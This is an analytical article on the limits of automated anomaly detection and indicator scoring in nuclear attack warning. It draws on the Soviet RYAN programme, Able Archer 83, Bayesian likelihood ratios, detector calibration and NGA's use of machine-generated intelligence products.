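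Cincinnati used software to look for clusters of emergency calls that might mean someone had contaminated the drinking water. It raised 85 alarms in two and a half years. Most came before May 2009, when the operators reduced the number of alarms by requiring more than 16 calls in a cluster, according to Haas, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Automated surveillance of 911 call data*. The average alarm had involved nine calls, so a real contamination that led nine people to call would no longer trigger one. The system's users said they still needed to understand how it would behave in a real incident.

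Satellite monitoring can do better when the target is distinctive. *Measuring economic activity from space* (2021) counted aircraft in flight around airports and found 616 false alarms among 30,958 detections, or less than one per airport per month. These were errors in recognising aircraft, but a pattern-of-life system can also raise an alert over an accurate count merely because that day's activity was unusual.

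### When many bases alert together

The table assumes that errors at different garrisons are independent, but they often share a cause. Fresh snow changes the appearance of every base in a region, and a national holiday empties all the car parks. A software update might cause the system to label fuel tankers as launchers at every base on the same morning. A sharper sensor could detect vehicles that the old one missed.

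Shared causes can make false alerts far more alarming without changing their yearly number. Suppose that on one day in 100 something affects every garrison, giving each a 50 per cent chance of a false alert, and that the rate on other days is low enough to keep the overall average at 1 per cent. The total is still about 146 a year, but half of them arrive on three or four days, with about 20 garrisons alerting at once. An analyst who trusted the table would expect five or more at once only every 56 years, and would rightly conclude that 20 was not a coincidence. But snow could produce much the same pattern of alerts as a coordinated dispersal of missiles.

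Measured false alarms cluster in this way. *Wavelength-Resolution SAR Ground Scene Prediction Based on Image Stack* (2022) reports a test in which radar change detection found 97 per cent of the vehicles researchers had placed, with 22 false alarms over 144 square kilometres. Ten of those false alarms came from one kind of artefact, which the researchers traced to the radar and how it forms images.

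The camera's angle can have a similar effect. In 2020, a Harvard team counted cars in 111 satellite images of six hospitals in Wuhan and reported a steep rise from August 2019, months before the first documented cases of COVID-19, according to DW. A BBC fact-check found that buildings hid some parking spaces in earlier images but not in a later one taken from a different angle, so some of the extra cars may have been there all along. The Daily Beast reported that Chris Biggers, a former NGA imagery analyst, found the same problem at several of the hospitals. The baseline was also thin, at about two images per hospital every three months, but the study still drew President Trump's attention.

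A more serious example comes from military warning. In *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025) looked for signs of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine in the orbits of 2,544 Russian space objects. They trained a separate model on each object's past orbits and counted an observation as anomalous if the model could not reproduce it closely. The share of anomalous observations was 0.19 per cent between February and August 2021, 3.01 per cent in the six months before the invasion, and 27.83 per cent in the two years after it. They concluded that such patterns could help warn of future wars.

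The timing of the training data may also explain the increase in anomalies. The data ended on 23 August 2021, so the models had learned from the quiet period. Anomalies rose from 671 in August to 4,297 in September, the first full month of new data. Orbits also drift naturally, which would make all 2,544 models less accurate over time, whatever Russia was planning. Some of the increase may well reflect military activity, but the study cannot show how much. Repeating it with training data that ended a year earlier, or with another country's satellites, would help separate the two causes.

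Warning analysts can run a similar check by monitoring places without missiles, such as lorry depots in the same region. If the depots also trigger alerts, snow or software is the likely cause. The check would not identify a nationwide exercise, because an exercise involves the missile bases but not the depots.

### Exercises, repairs and preparation for war

An alert can be correct that activity is unusual even when the activity isn't hostile. The cause may be an exercise or defensive dispersal, but it may also be a leaking roof that forces crews to empty a garage, or a new commander who moves training from Tuesdays to Fridays.

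Withorne, in *Using emerging technology for escalation management*, used public satellite images to count the missile submarines of Russia's Northern Fleet at their home port of Gadzhiyevo. Five of the seven in service were there on 23 February 2022, the day before the invasion of Ukraine, and probably only two on 26 February. Withorne notes that deployments this large usually happen only in strategic nuclear exercises. In October 2022, when Russia was making nuclear threats and also holding such an exercise, one or two submarines were in port. The normal number seems to be three or four, so both low counts were unusual, but an analyst could not tell from the counts alone which one accompanied a scheduled exercise.

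Governments can reduce this ambiguity by announcing what they plan to do. Under a 1989 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union were to notify each other of one major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers each year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The 1991 START treaty added a separate category of notice for "operational dispersals". According to the Federation, the treaty also let a country suspend its other notifications during such a dispersal, so the other side could lose this information when it most wanted it.

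To learn the difference between an exercise and preparation for an attack, a model would need examples of both, so more data on ordinary days will not help. Lake and colleagues could train software to sort health alarms because experts had already judged 67,505 of them, including roughly 70 that called for action. Even so, their best model recognised only about half of the important ones. Kurtenbach and colleagues had only one invasion to study. There are no satellite images of preparations for a nuclear attack, because the only nuclear attacks took place in 1945, before satellites existed. Kurtenbach and colleagues suggest using military exercises as a substitute, but a model trained on exercises would mainly learn to recognise exercises.

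Kurtenbach and colleagues also show how easily an anomaly can take on a military meaning. One of the most distinctive patterns in their data came from SamSat-218D, a small educational satellite from a university in Samara, which circled the Earth faster and faster in the weeks before the invasion. Satellites speed up as they sink towards the atmosphere, so it may simply have been falling out of orbit.

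Normal activity of one kind does not show that a force is behaving normally overall. In April 2022, two months into the invasion of Ukraine, General Glen VanHerck, the commander of NORAD and US Northern Command, told the Defense Writers Group (2022) that Russian bomber flights towards North America were "within norms", at roughly the average of the past decade. He was comfortable with the readiness of his forces given the warning signs he had seen. This was a sensible use of a baseline, but it covered only one kind of flight in one direction, and the same bomber force was then at war in Ukraine.

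### The American experiments and NATO's pilot

VanHerck's commands had already tried to automate such comparisons in three Global Information Dominance Experiments between December 2020 and July 2021. The first, a table-top exercise with US Strategic Command and others, tested AI-generated early warnings of movements by major adversaries, according to U.S. Northern Command (2021). The second, in March 2021, tested Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia, three software tools for decision-makers. The third included all 11 of the Pentagon's combatant commands, and its first stage dealt with cheaper ways to deliver rapid indications and warnings, The Watch (2021) reported.

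VanHerck explained the method in a press briefing (*NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing*, 2021). Software learns the average number of cars in a car park that matters to an adversary, and a change beyond a set limit triggers an alert. Someone then points another sensor, such as an imaging satellite, at the site. "I'm talking not minutes and hours, I'm talking days," he said of the extra warning.

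VanHerck described this more modestly than The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which compared it to science fiction. He said the satellites and radars were already collecting the information, but analysts were getting to it late. If so, most of the days gained are days an image would otherwise have waited for someone to look at it. This is a real benefit and does not depend on predicting anything. Its size remains unclear because much of the third experiment is classified, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021), and the public accounts do not give the number of alerts or the share that were false.

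A reporter at the briefing asked whether the system could create a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which officials who already feared an adversary read the data as confirmation. VanHerck replied that people would still make every decision and that earlier knowledge would make escalation less likely, because leaders would have time to telephone the other side or position forces as a deterrent. This is persuasive when the alert is correct, but after a false alert the United States would be moving real forces in response to nothing, and the adversary's analysts could record the movement as a departure from American routine.

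NATO is now testing a commercial service of this kind. SINBAD (Smart Indicators and Warning Broad Area Detection) uses daily images from Planet to watch garrisons, ports, airfields and logistics sites in Russia, Ukraine and other areas. It also draws on radar satellites and more than nine years of past data, and its software alerts users to irregularities and movements, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. Planet describes the change as a move from watching chosen targets to looking for anomalies over broad areas, according to Via Satellite's *Planet Wins New NATO Intelligence Deal* (2025). The wider search also multiplies the number of tests. If Van Etten's results apply to SINBAD's daily images, those images would show new buildings and large concentrations of equipment much better than a single parked launcher.

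NATO's descriptions of SINBAD differ in confidence. Its product page presents the service as helping allies to "anticipate, pre-empt and respond to Russian provocations". NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO's Two Strategic Commands Help Field SINBAD to Assess Commercial Monitoring* (May 2026) calls it a pilot. The alliance is still assessing how well the service performs, where it is useful, whether its models and alerts help in practice, and how it might fit into NATO's wider procedures. Neither description mentions nuclear warning as a purpose, or gives how many alerts SINBAD raises in a week or what share of them analysts dismiss.

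## Scoring the signs of an attack

An unusual launcher count at one garrison is weak evidence of what a government intends. Warning analysts therefore combine it with the other signs on an indicator list, which they write in advance so that nobody has to decide during a crisis what counts as a sign.

The KGB, the Soviet Union's security and foreign intelligence service, wrote a long list of indicators to detect an American nuclear attack. The list, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), starts with steps the United States would have to take, such as making the political decision to attack. It then gives events that would accompany each step, such as extraordinary meetings of the National Security Council. For each event, it gives signs an outsider could see, such as a crowded White House car park or former presidents arriving in Washington.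 The military signs include bans on leave, a sudden end to routine maintenance at missile launch sites, and nuclear bombs leaving storage for aircraft that are not normally on alert.

### From a list to a probability

The simplest score counts the signs present, but this gives a crowded car park the same importance as a nuclear bomb leaving its store. A better score weights each sign by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the sign is if an attack is coming than if it is not. If the car park is crowded on a third of days when no attack is coming, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 3, even if it would be crowded before every attack.

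Bayes' rule combines these ratios with the probability of an attack before anyone looked at the signs. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The prior and posterior odds are the odds of an attack before and after the evidence, and each LR is the likelihood ratio of one sign. Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Five signs appear, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. Together they multiply the odds by 100,000, to about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91 per cent.

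A points system can do the same calculation. If a tenfold likelihood ratio earns one point, the prior odds are worth minus four and the five signs add five, for a total of plus one, which again means odds of 10 to 1. Many scoring systems add up points this way, though no one has worked out what likelihood ratio a point represents.

### Five signs, one cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an attack is coming, learning that one sign is present does not change the probability of the others. Signs of military activity rarely meet this condition. A single order to a missile division can cancel leave, double the guard, bring in fuel trucks, increase radio traffic and empty the garages. An analyst who has seen one of these signs could have predicted the other four, so they add no further evidence of an attack.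 The combined likelihood ratio is therefore still 10, and the probability of an attack is 0.1 per cent.

Most real cases lie between these extremes, and exercises then limit how strongly the signs can indicate an attack. Suppose each sign appears on 90 per cent of days before an attack and 9 per cent of ordinary days, which gives the ratio of 10. Suppose also that exercises take place on 2 per cent of ordinary days and produce each sign as reliably as an attack would. All five signs then appear together on 59 per cent of days before an attack and about 1.2 per cent of ordinary days, so the combined ratio is 50.

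| How the five signs are related | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100,000 | 91% |
| Exercises on 2% of days also produce them | 50 | 0.5% |
| One cause produces all five | 10 | 0.1% |

Even ten or a hundred signs of the same kind could not raise the true combined ratio above 50, because an exercise would produce them too. A program that multiplied ten ratios of 10 would nevertheless put the odds of an attack at a million to one in favour. Only a sign that exercises do not produce can raise the true ratio above 50.

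This is the main weakness of automated scoring, and it is hard to notice because each likelihood ratio can be correct when tested alone while the total is wrong by a factor of thousands. The error grows as an agency adds sensors and indicators, usually to become more certain. It is largest during big exercises and political crises, when many signs appear together and a false alarm would do the most harm.

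Many of the signs on the KGB's list had shared causes. Almost any serious foreign crisis would bring officials back early from holiday, cancel their trips, keep offices open on Sundays and put more guards around the White House, and each of these was a separate entry. Leave bans appeared at least twice, once for American bases abroad and once for NATO forces. The list also treated exercises inconsistently, so the same exercise could rule out one sign and trigger another. One entry counted unusual activity by NATO staffs only if no large staff exercise explained it, while another counted units held in training areas "under the pretext to conduct exercises".

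East Germany's secret police and intelligence service, the Stasi, later proposed additions to the list that made even fewer observations reassuring. The Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) suggested treating both a reinforcement of Western intelligence officers abroad and a reduction in their activity as signs of tension, along with efforts to keep to the usual routine when events should have made Western services busier. Under Bayes' rule, not every possible observation can raise the odds of an attack, so if more activity and less activity are both evidence for one, normal activity must be evidence against it.

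### Why Moscow began RYAN

The KGB list belonged to a programme called RYAN, whose name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Much of what is public about the programme's early years comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The US government declassified most of the review in 2015.

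In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He made warning of a nuclear attack the KGB's top priority, and the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, took on the same mission. Andropov set up a special institute to run the programme. The institute had to have its first reporting requirements ready by November, and Andropov refused its request for more time. Some officers in the field thought the rush had produced bad requirements.

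Soviet leaders had reasons to fear a surprise attack. Miles (2020) points out in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that their generation remembered the German invasion of 1941. According to the board, no Soviet long-range bombers were ready for immediate take-off, and most missile submarines were in port. NATO was also about to receive American Pershing II missiles, which by Soviet calculations would give Moscow about eight minutes' warning. Those calculations relied on mistaken intelligence from Warsaw Pact sources, which put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometres. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany.

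Andropov was less alarmed in private, at least in July 1981, when he told the head of the Stasi that the United States was "preparing for war" but "not willing to start a war". He thought Washington wanted enough military superiority to win without fighting, but added that he might be wrong. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer quote the conversation in *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

### The model that compared the superpowers

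RYAN also had a computer model, which the KGB developed in the 1970s and started using in 1979. It was meant to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. According to the board, the database held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that had seemed decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

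The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. The KGB's experts wanted a score of at least 70 and considered the Soviet Union safe at 60. By 1984 the score was 45. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage in the board's review links a score below 40 to a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks. But the board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans or that the Politburo, the ruling committee, had made contingency plans based on it.

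The score of 45 measured the balance of power, not the probability of an attack. The KGB could treat it as a warning only by assuming that the United States might strike once it was far enough ahead, and none of the 40,000 items could test that assumption. The United States had been much further ahead in nuclear weapons in the 1950s and had not attacked, so even a perfect measure of the balance could have been useless as a warning.

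The board guessed that Soviet leaders trusted the model because almost all of them had trained as engineers, but some officials clearly did not trust computers. Miles reports that Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, noted that American systems had often mistaken geese or forest fires for Soviet attacks, and thought Moscow should be just as sceptical of its own systems.

RYAN had a weighted score for national power, but it never seems to have had a comparable score for the signs of an attack, or a sound way to turn its long checklist of them into odds. In his part of *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, reports finding no ranking, weights or tipping point in the documents on the indicators. In 1986 the Stasi could cover 226 of the 292 signs on the list to some degree, but it was still trying to choose the "key indicators" and had not worked out how to use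 computers for the task.

### Reporting what Moscow wanted

In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its London station a standing order with 20 tasks. Officers had to watch the places where leaders made nuclear decisions, check the stocks in blood banks, and keep track of the heads of churches and banks. Officers in the United States also had to follow the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. Later instructions to London added slaughterhouses and post offices.

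The stations had to report every two weeks, even when they had nothing new. This was a good rule in principle, because the absence of a sign is also evidence. With the figures used above, a missing sign would cut the odds of an attack to about a ninth, if someone had looked for it. But the London station often missed the deadline and sent alarming scraps of information instead.

According to the board, none of the London officers who worked on the requirement believed that an attack was near, but they still forwarded what Moscow had asked for. One sent a story about a local campaign for blood donors because the instructions mentioned blood drives, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the station sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent a second urgent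 message after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles. The reports usually left out the context and the source, so a reader in Moscow could not tell that a secret cable came from a newspaper article.

The board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which worried leaders demanded more reports, and the extra reports made them more worried. The reporting rule had made the reports useless as evidence. An officer who forwards every story about blood donors will do so whether or not an attack is coming. Under Bayes' rule, each such report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave the odds of an attack unchanged, however many arrive.

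Some people inside the programme saw part of the problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a warning from the KGB general Lev Shapkin against being deceived by the number of signs. About a third of American nuclear forces were always ready, so a real attack might produce few signs, and Shapkin wanted the list to contain only steps that an attacker could not skip. The KGB also gave officers abroad tasks drawn from the list but withheld the list itself, partly to avoid stock answers, though the blood-donor report suggests that the tasks alone were enough to produce them.

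The programme continued after the fears behind it had faded. According to Schaefer and colleagues, monthly reports on signs of a surprise attack continued until at least April 1989, and one from September 1987 covered the plan to eliminate the missiles that had worried Moscow.

### How frightened were Soviet leaders in 1983?

The best-known test of RYAN was Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983 in which headquarters staff practised releasing nuclear weapons. NATO held the exercise every year, but the 1983 exercise used a new procedure for release orders and simulated a move through each alert phase up to a general alert. It also took place at a tense time. In September, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner and Petrov had dismissed a false launch warning, and the first Pershing II missiles were about to arrive.

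The board had "little doubt" that Soviet fear of the exercise was real, but found its depth "difficult to gauge". Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and almost all other flying stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later described an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November that reported an alert at American bases. The board also acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

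Miles argues that the story of a near-war during Able Archer is wrong. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYAN "have yet to be taken", so RYAN could hardly have persuaded anyone that an attack was coming. The link between RYAN and Able Archer rests on Gordievsky's account, and nobody has found his telegram in the archives. Warsaw Pact intelligence services knew the exercise's script beforehand, and the Stasi had a spy at NATO headquarters who saw no preparation for war. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after the airliner incident, but its two meetings after Able Archer, on 15 and 24 November, dealt mostly with domestic matters. Miles also dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use. Commanders who expected a real strike under cover of the exercise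 would have had the most reason to stay on alert that day. According to the board's review, forces had returned to normal by 11 November.

The National Security Archive (2018), however, says the Soviet records it published confirm that senior figures in intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared, "to varying degrees", a first strike under cover of that autumn's exercises. Several of Miles's witnesses were former Soviet officials speaking decades later, who may have preferred to remember themselves as calm, and the KGB's archives remain closed to most researchers.

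Some Soviet units took real precautions and some senior officials were afraid, but nothing public shows that the leadership considered striking first. Miles's argument is strongest against the claim that RYAN raised the alarm. It is weaker against the claim that Soviet commanders worried about the exercise, because they could have worried without RYAN. The disagreement about how far the programme had advanced may come partly from its name, which covered both a working model of the balance of power and a system, still in development, for tracking signs of an attack.

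In the board's opinion, American analysts made the opposite mistake. In May and August 1984 they told the president that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they explained away the facts that did not fit. Warsaw Pact spies had changed what they were looking for, but nobody connected this with the American warning system's list of key indicators. The board recommended giving every plausible explanation two weights, one for its likelihood and one for the damage if the government wrongly rejected it. A 10 per cent chance that the Soviet Union was truly afraid could justify changing an exercise, even if propaganda was the more likely explanation.

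### What machine learning changes

Soviet experts chose their weights by judgement, looking back to the 1940s, whereas a machine-learning model fits its weights to past cases. If it trains on all the signs together, it can learn that leave bans and extra guards usually coincide and avoid counting them twice, while a program that multiplies separate ratios treats them as independent evidence. An agency with years of records could measure how often five signs appear together on ordinary days, a figure that the independence assumption gets badly wrong.

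Even a long record can support only a limited likelihood ratio. Suppose the five signs never appeared together in ten years of ordinary days. If each day counts as a separate test, that would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the combination occurs on fewer than about 1 in 1,200 such days. If the signs were certain to appear before an attack, the record would support a likelihood ratio of about 1,200. That would raise the probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 11 per cent, not to the 91 per cent that came from multiplying. Exercises last for days, so ten years contain far fewer than 3,650 separate tests, and the ratio the record can support is even lower.

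The other half of the likelihood ratio, how often the signs appear before a nuclear attack, cannot come from data. Developers have to use the rate for conventional invasions instead or ask experts for an estimate, as the KGB did with less advanced software.

The Politburo received reports from RYAN's model once a month, while a modern system could update its score with every satellite pass. That would let analysts withdraw a mistake within hours. But launchers still outside their garages on the second day add little new evidence, so the system should update only on what has changed. If it applied a likelihood ratio of 10 to this one sign every morning, it would raise the probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 91 per cent in five days, even if nothing new had happened.

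People could also read the KGB's list and object to it. The head of the Stasi complained that it was too narrow, and Markus Wolf, his foreign intelligence chief, thought the whole effort was a waste of time. A neural network's learned features are much harder to inspect. Shaya's radar networks, for example, had partly learned to recognise the ground around a vehicle. A warning model trained on intelligence records could similarly learn to associate crises with more satellite images and longer reports. Officials who feared an attack would then order more collection, which would raise the score. This would repeat the RYAN cycle, but without officers in London who could notice that something was wrong.

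Software would at least remove one cause of the original cycle, the desire to please superiors. Automated collection can also record ordinary days as thoroughly as alarming ones, which the London station failed to do. The Stasi had already concluded that analysts could judge unusual signs only if they continuously monitored the normal situation, and machines are better suited to that monitoring than officers counting parked cars.

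No government appears to have published the accuracy of an automated score for nuclear attack. Forecasts of ordinary wars are easier to check. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run ViEWS, which publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict that anyone can compare with the later toll. High accuracy can still mean little when the event is rare. If 10 wars began in a year among 190 countries, a program that predicted peace for every country in every month would be right 99.6 per cent of the time and miss all 10. Its developers could discover this by counting the wars it missed. The developers of a nuclear-warning model can count its false alarms, but they can't measure its detection rate because they have no attacks to test it on.

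## From a machine detection to an intelligence judgement

Before a detection or an indicator score reaches a leader, analysts have to interpret it in writing. In the earlier garrison example, software counted six launchers outside, where two is usual. Analysts could judge this to be a "routine exercise", "dispersal in fear of attack" or "preparation to fire", and the count fits all three.

### The route through the agency

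A machine detection first joins a queue for review. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that NGA, the American imagery agency, gets "millions of detects" a day and uses AI to help sift them. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth directed the agency from June 2022 until November 2025. If analysts checked each detection in 1.2 seconds, as reviewers did in the Missouri search for missile sites, one million would take about 42 eight-hour shifts. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, told Congress that the volume of data NGA takes in would more than triple by fiscal year 2032.

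A nuclear garrison would presumably rank high in the queue. An analyst opens the image, compares it with older ones and checks whether the six shapes could be fuel tankers. If the picture is poor, the analyst requests another, perhaps from a radar satellite. During exercises in 2024, NGA tested a simpler tool that cut the time to write such a request from 60 minutes to five.

The analyst then drafts a report, and specialists at other agencies comment on it. For example, an agency that intercepts radio signals might know that the missile crews have been discussing an exercise all week. This step depends on agencies sharing their work. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, cited eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter in reporting that sharing on Iran and other threats had slowed across the US government and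 in some cases had temporarily stopped.

In *Transforming Terrain*, a public interview from the Council on Foreign Relations, Whitworth said that 1,000 to 1,500 NGA staff work alongside military commanders and can give them what they ask for without headquarters' permission. At headquarters, analysts typically finish their overnight products by 4:00 a.m., and some of these products go to the highest levels of government. Whitworth discussed the products with his staff at 8:45, in a meeting that always opened with the same graphic showing what NGA knew and did not know about a possible escalation to nuclear weapons.

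### What a score of 0.9 means

Intelligence agencies had trouble expressing uncertainty long before they used machine learning. *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay by the CIA's Sherman Kent, describes an American estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. According to *ICs Struggle to Express*, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting percentages into two of its main product lines in January 1976.

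American analysts now work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has since amended. The directive gives seven degrees of likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
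| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that an attack is unlikely. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Analysts must also separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations, and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

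A detector's score of 0.9 usually does not belong under "very likely" in the table. In the Missouri search, 2,079 image chips scored 0.9 or more, but the 16 known missile sites appeared in only about 256 chips in total, so at most about one in eight of those high scores was right.

The missing property is calibration. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the objects it scores at 0.9 really are launchers. In symbols, for every score s:

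P(launcher | score = s) = s

Developers test calibration by grouping detections with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that proved correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found an average gap of about 17 percentage points for one large network that sorted photographs into 100 categories. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a single number, fitted on held-back images, reduced the gap to about 1 point. So poor calibration is often easy to correct if the new images resemble those used for the correction.

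A search for launchers breaks that condition even if the pictures look the same, because the base rate changes. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on test images, one in five of which shows a launcher. On those images, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The odds before looking were 1 to 4, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 9 ÷ ¼ = 36. If the agency then runs the model on imagery in which one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, the same score gives odds of 36 to 999, or a probability of 3.5 per cent, which the directive would call "almost no chance" rather than "very likely".

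At a known missile garrison the base rate is much higher, so 0.9 might be about right. But the score applies to a single vehicle. If all six detections are calibrated at 0.9 and their errors are independent, the chance that all six are launchers is 53 per cent. The model was also not trained to assess whether the crews are preparing to fire.

A detector score of 0.9 does not amount to "high confidence" either. Under the directive, analysts should weigh factors such as the age of the information, gaps in it and possible deception. A score based on one picture cannot account for the picture being three days old or the adversary owning inflatable launchers, so a decoy can score 0.99.

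The directive does not mention machine learning, so analysts have no official way to convert a score into one of the directive's seven terms. A former practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief says that analysts seldom consult the seven-point scale, and that much of the best work reaches customers in emails and phone calls, where the scale hardly fits. In a crisis, emails and phone calls would probably make up a larger share of the traffic.

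### Products that no person has checked

NGA has begun to send out some products with no person involved in the process. In June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth described a standard template that labels them "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 American intelligence organisations to use such a label routinely. He named combatant commanders, the secretary of defense and the president as readers, and wanted them to know what they were looking at so that they could ask further questions.

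The label includes a matrix that shows which steps a machine performed, such as interpreting the image or distributing the result. Software fills it in automatically. NGA declined to release a picture of the label or its full wording, so it may contain more than Whitworth described. Nothing in his description suggests that readers learn how often the model is wrong or whether anyone has tested it on the kind of terrain in the image.

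Labelling is still clearly better than leaving readers to guess, but the label can be lost when another analyst cites the product in a longer assessment. The directive requires a description of sources and methods, and a careful writer would mention that no person had looked at the image, though a writer short of space might credit only NGA.

Whitworth also said that in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, the model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". The remark covers the work that matters here, but it is tentative, and he did not describe a rule that would enforce it. His successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, promised in May 2026 that people would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". An order to raise the alert level is obviously such a decision, but sending out a launcher count may not seem like one, even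 though the order could depend on it. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026) reported that the agency was still finishing its framework for using AI when Bredenkamp made this promise.

### Accrediting the models

NGA also wants users to know how much testing a model has had. In September 2024 it launched a pilot, Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), which examines how developers built and tested a model (NGA, 2024). ExecutiveGov reported that Whitworth wanted to rule out "hobby shops" and stressed the need for reliable training data and tested processes.

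The scheme Whitworth outlined to the Council on Foreign Relations has four levels, and a model must pass each one before it can try for the next. Level one covers the documentation, the training regimen and the certification of the people involved. Level two adds the data that developers used to build the model. Assessors do not examine the model's outputs against its inputs until level three, so a model could hold the lowest accreditation before they had done this. Whitworth did not expect any model to reach level four for some time.

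By May 2025 NGA had accredited two models, one used by NGA Maven, the agency's main detection system, and one developed by another intelligence organisation. A year later the agency opened what it called a computer vision model accreditation campaign and invited companies into a 90-day process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Success could help a company win government contracts, because buyers would treat its model as already vetted. As of early December 2026, NGA does not appear to have published how many models have passed since the first two, what levels they reached or how often they err.

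Accreditation can screen out careless work, but it cannot establish whether a particular detection is right. The base rate, or how common real targets are among the images searched, depends on the search rather than the model. A network that passed on images of open ground could also fail in woodland, as Shaya's radar network did.

### How a mistake gains weight

Suppose the software counts six launchers at the garrison, but four of them are fuel tankers. Agencies usually respond to an unusual count by taking more pictures, which is also the best chance of catching the mistake, because a sharper image might show the tankers' hoses. But more pictures also create more opportunities to see something odd. If 5 per cent of images of a quiet base contain something that looks suspicious, an agency that photographs the base once a week has a 5 per cent chance of finding it in a given week. With daily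 images the chance rises to 30 per cent, even though nothing at the base has changed.

American analysts made this error about Iraq without machine learning. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 on the false belief that Iraq had chemical weapons. Analysts had relied heavily on images of a type of tanker truck that they associated with such weapons. They had also seen more activity at suspected sites, and did not realise that the apparent increase might only reflect more frequent photography.

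Software can now start the same process by itself. Pierson describes an automated "tipping and cueing" engine, which uses one detection to direct further collection. After someone identified a container ship as possibly suspicious, the engine kept it under continuous watch. New hints can also send analysts back to old images, which Whitworth says is how most of his agency's "eureka moments" happen. A false hint would send them back too, and a large archive will usually contain something that seems to fit. Satellites and analysts assigned to the wrong garrison are also unavailable to watch another one.

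The same error can also appear in several reports without any new images. According to Whitworth in 2025, more than 35 tools in the American services and commands draw on NGA Maven. If the same detector labels the tankers as launchers in several of these tools, an NGA product, a regional command's update and an ally's summary may each report six launchers. An all-source analyst should count the three reports as one piece of evidence because they all rest on one reading of one image, even though they come from different organisations and look like corroboration.

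Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it too is older than machine learning. The Silberman–Robb commission found that the American belief in Iraqi mobile laboratories for biological weapons depended almost entirely on one informant, codenamed Curveball, who was lying. Machine learning adds a version that would be harder to trace. Whitworth said NGA has started training commercial models on its own past reports. If an old report misidentified the tankers as launchers, a model trained on it may repeat the error years later, and the report would not appear among the model's cited sources.

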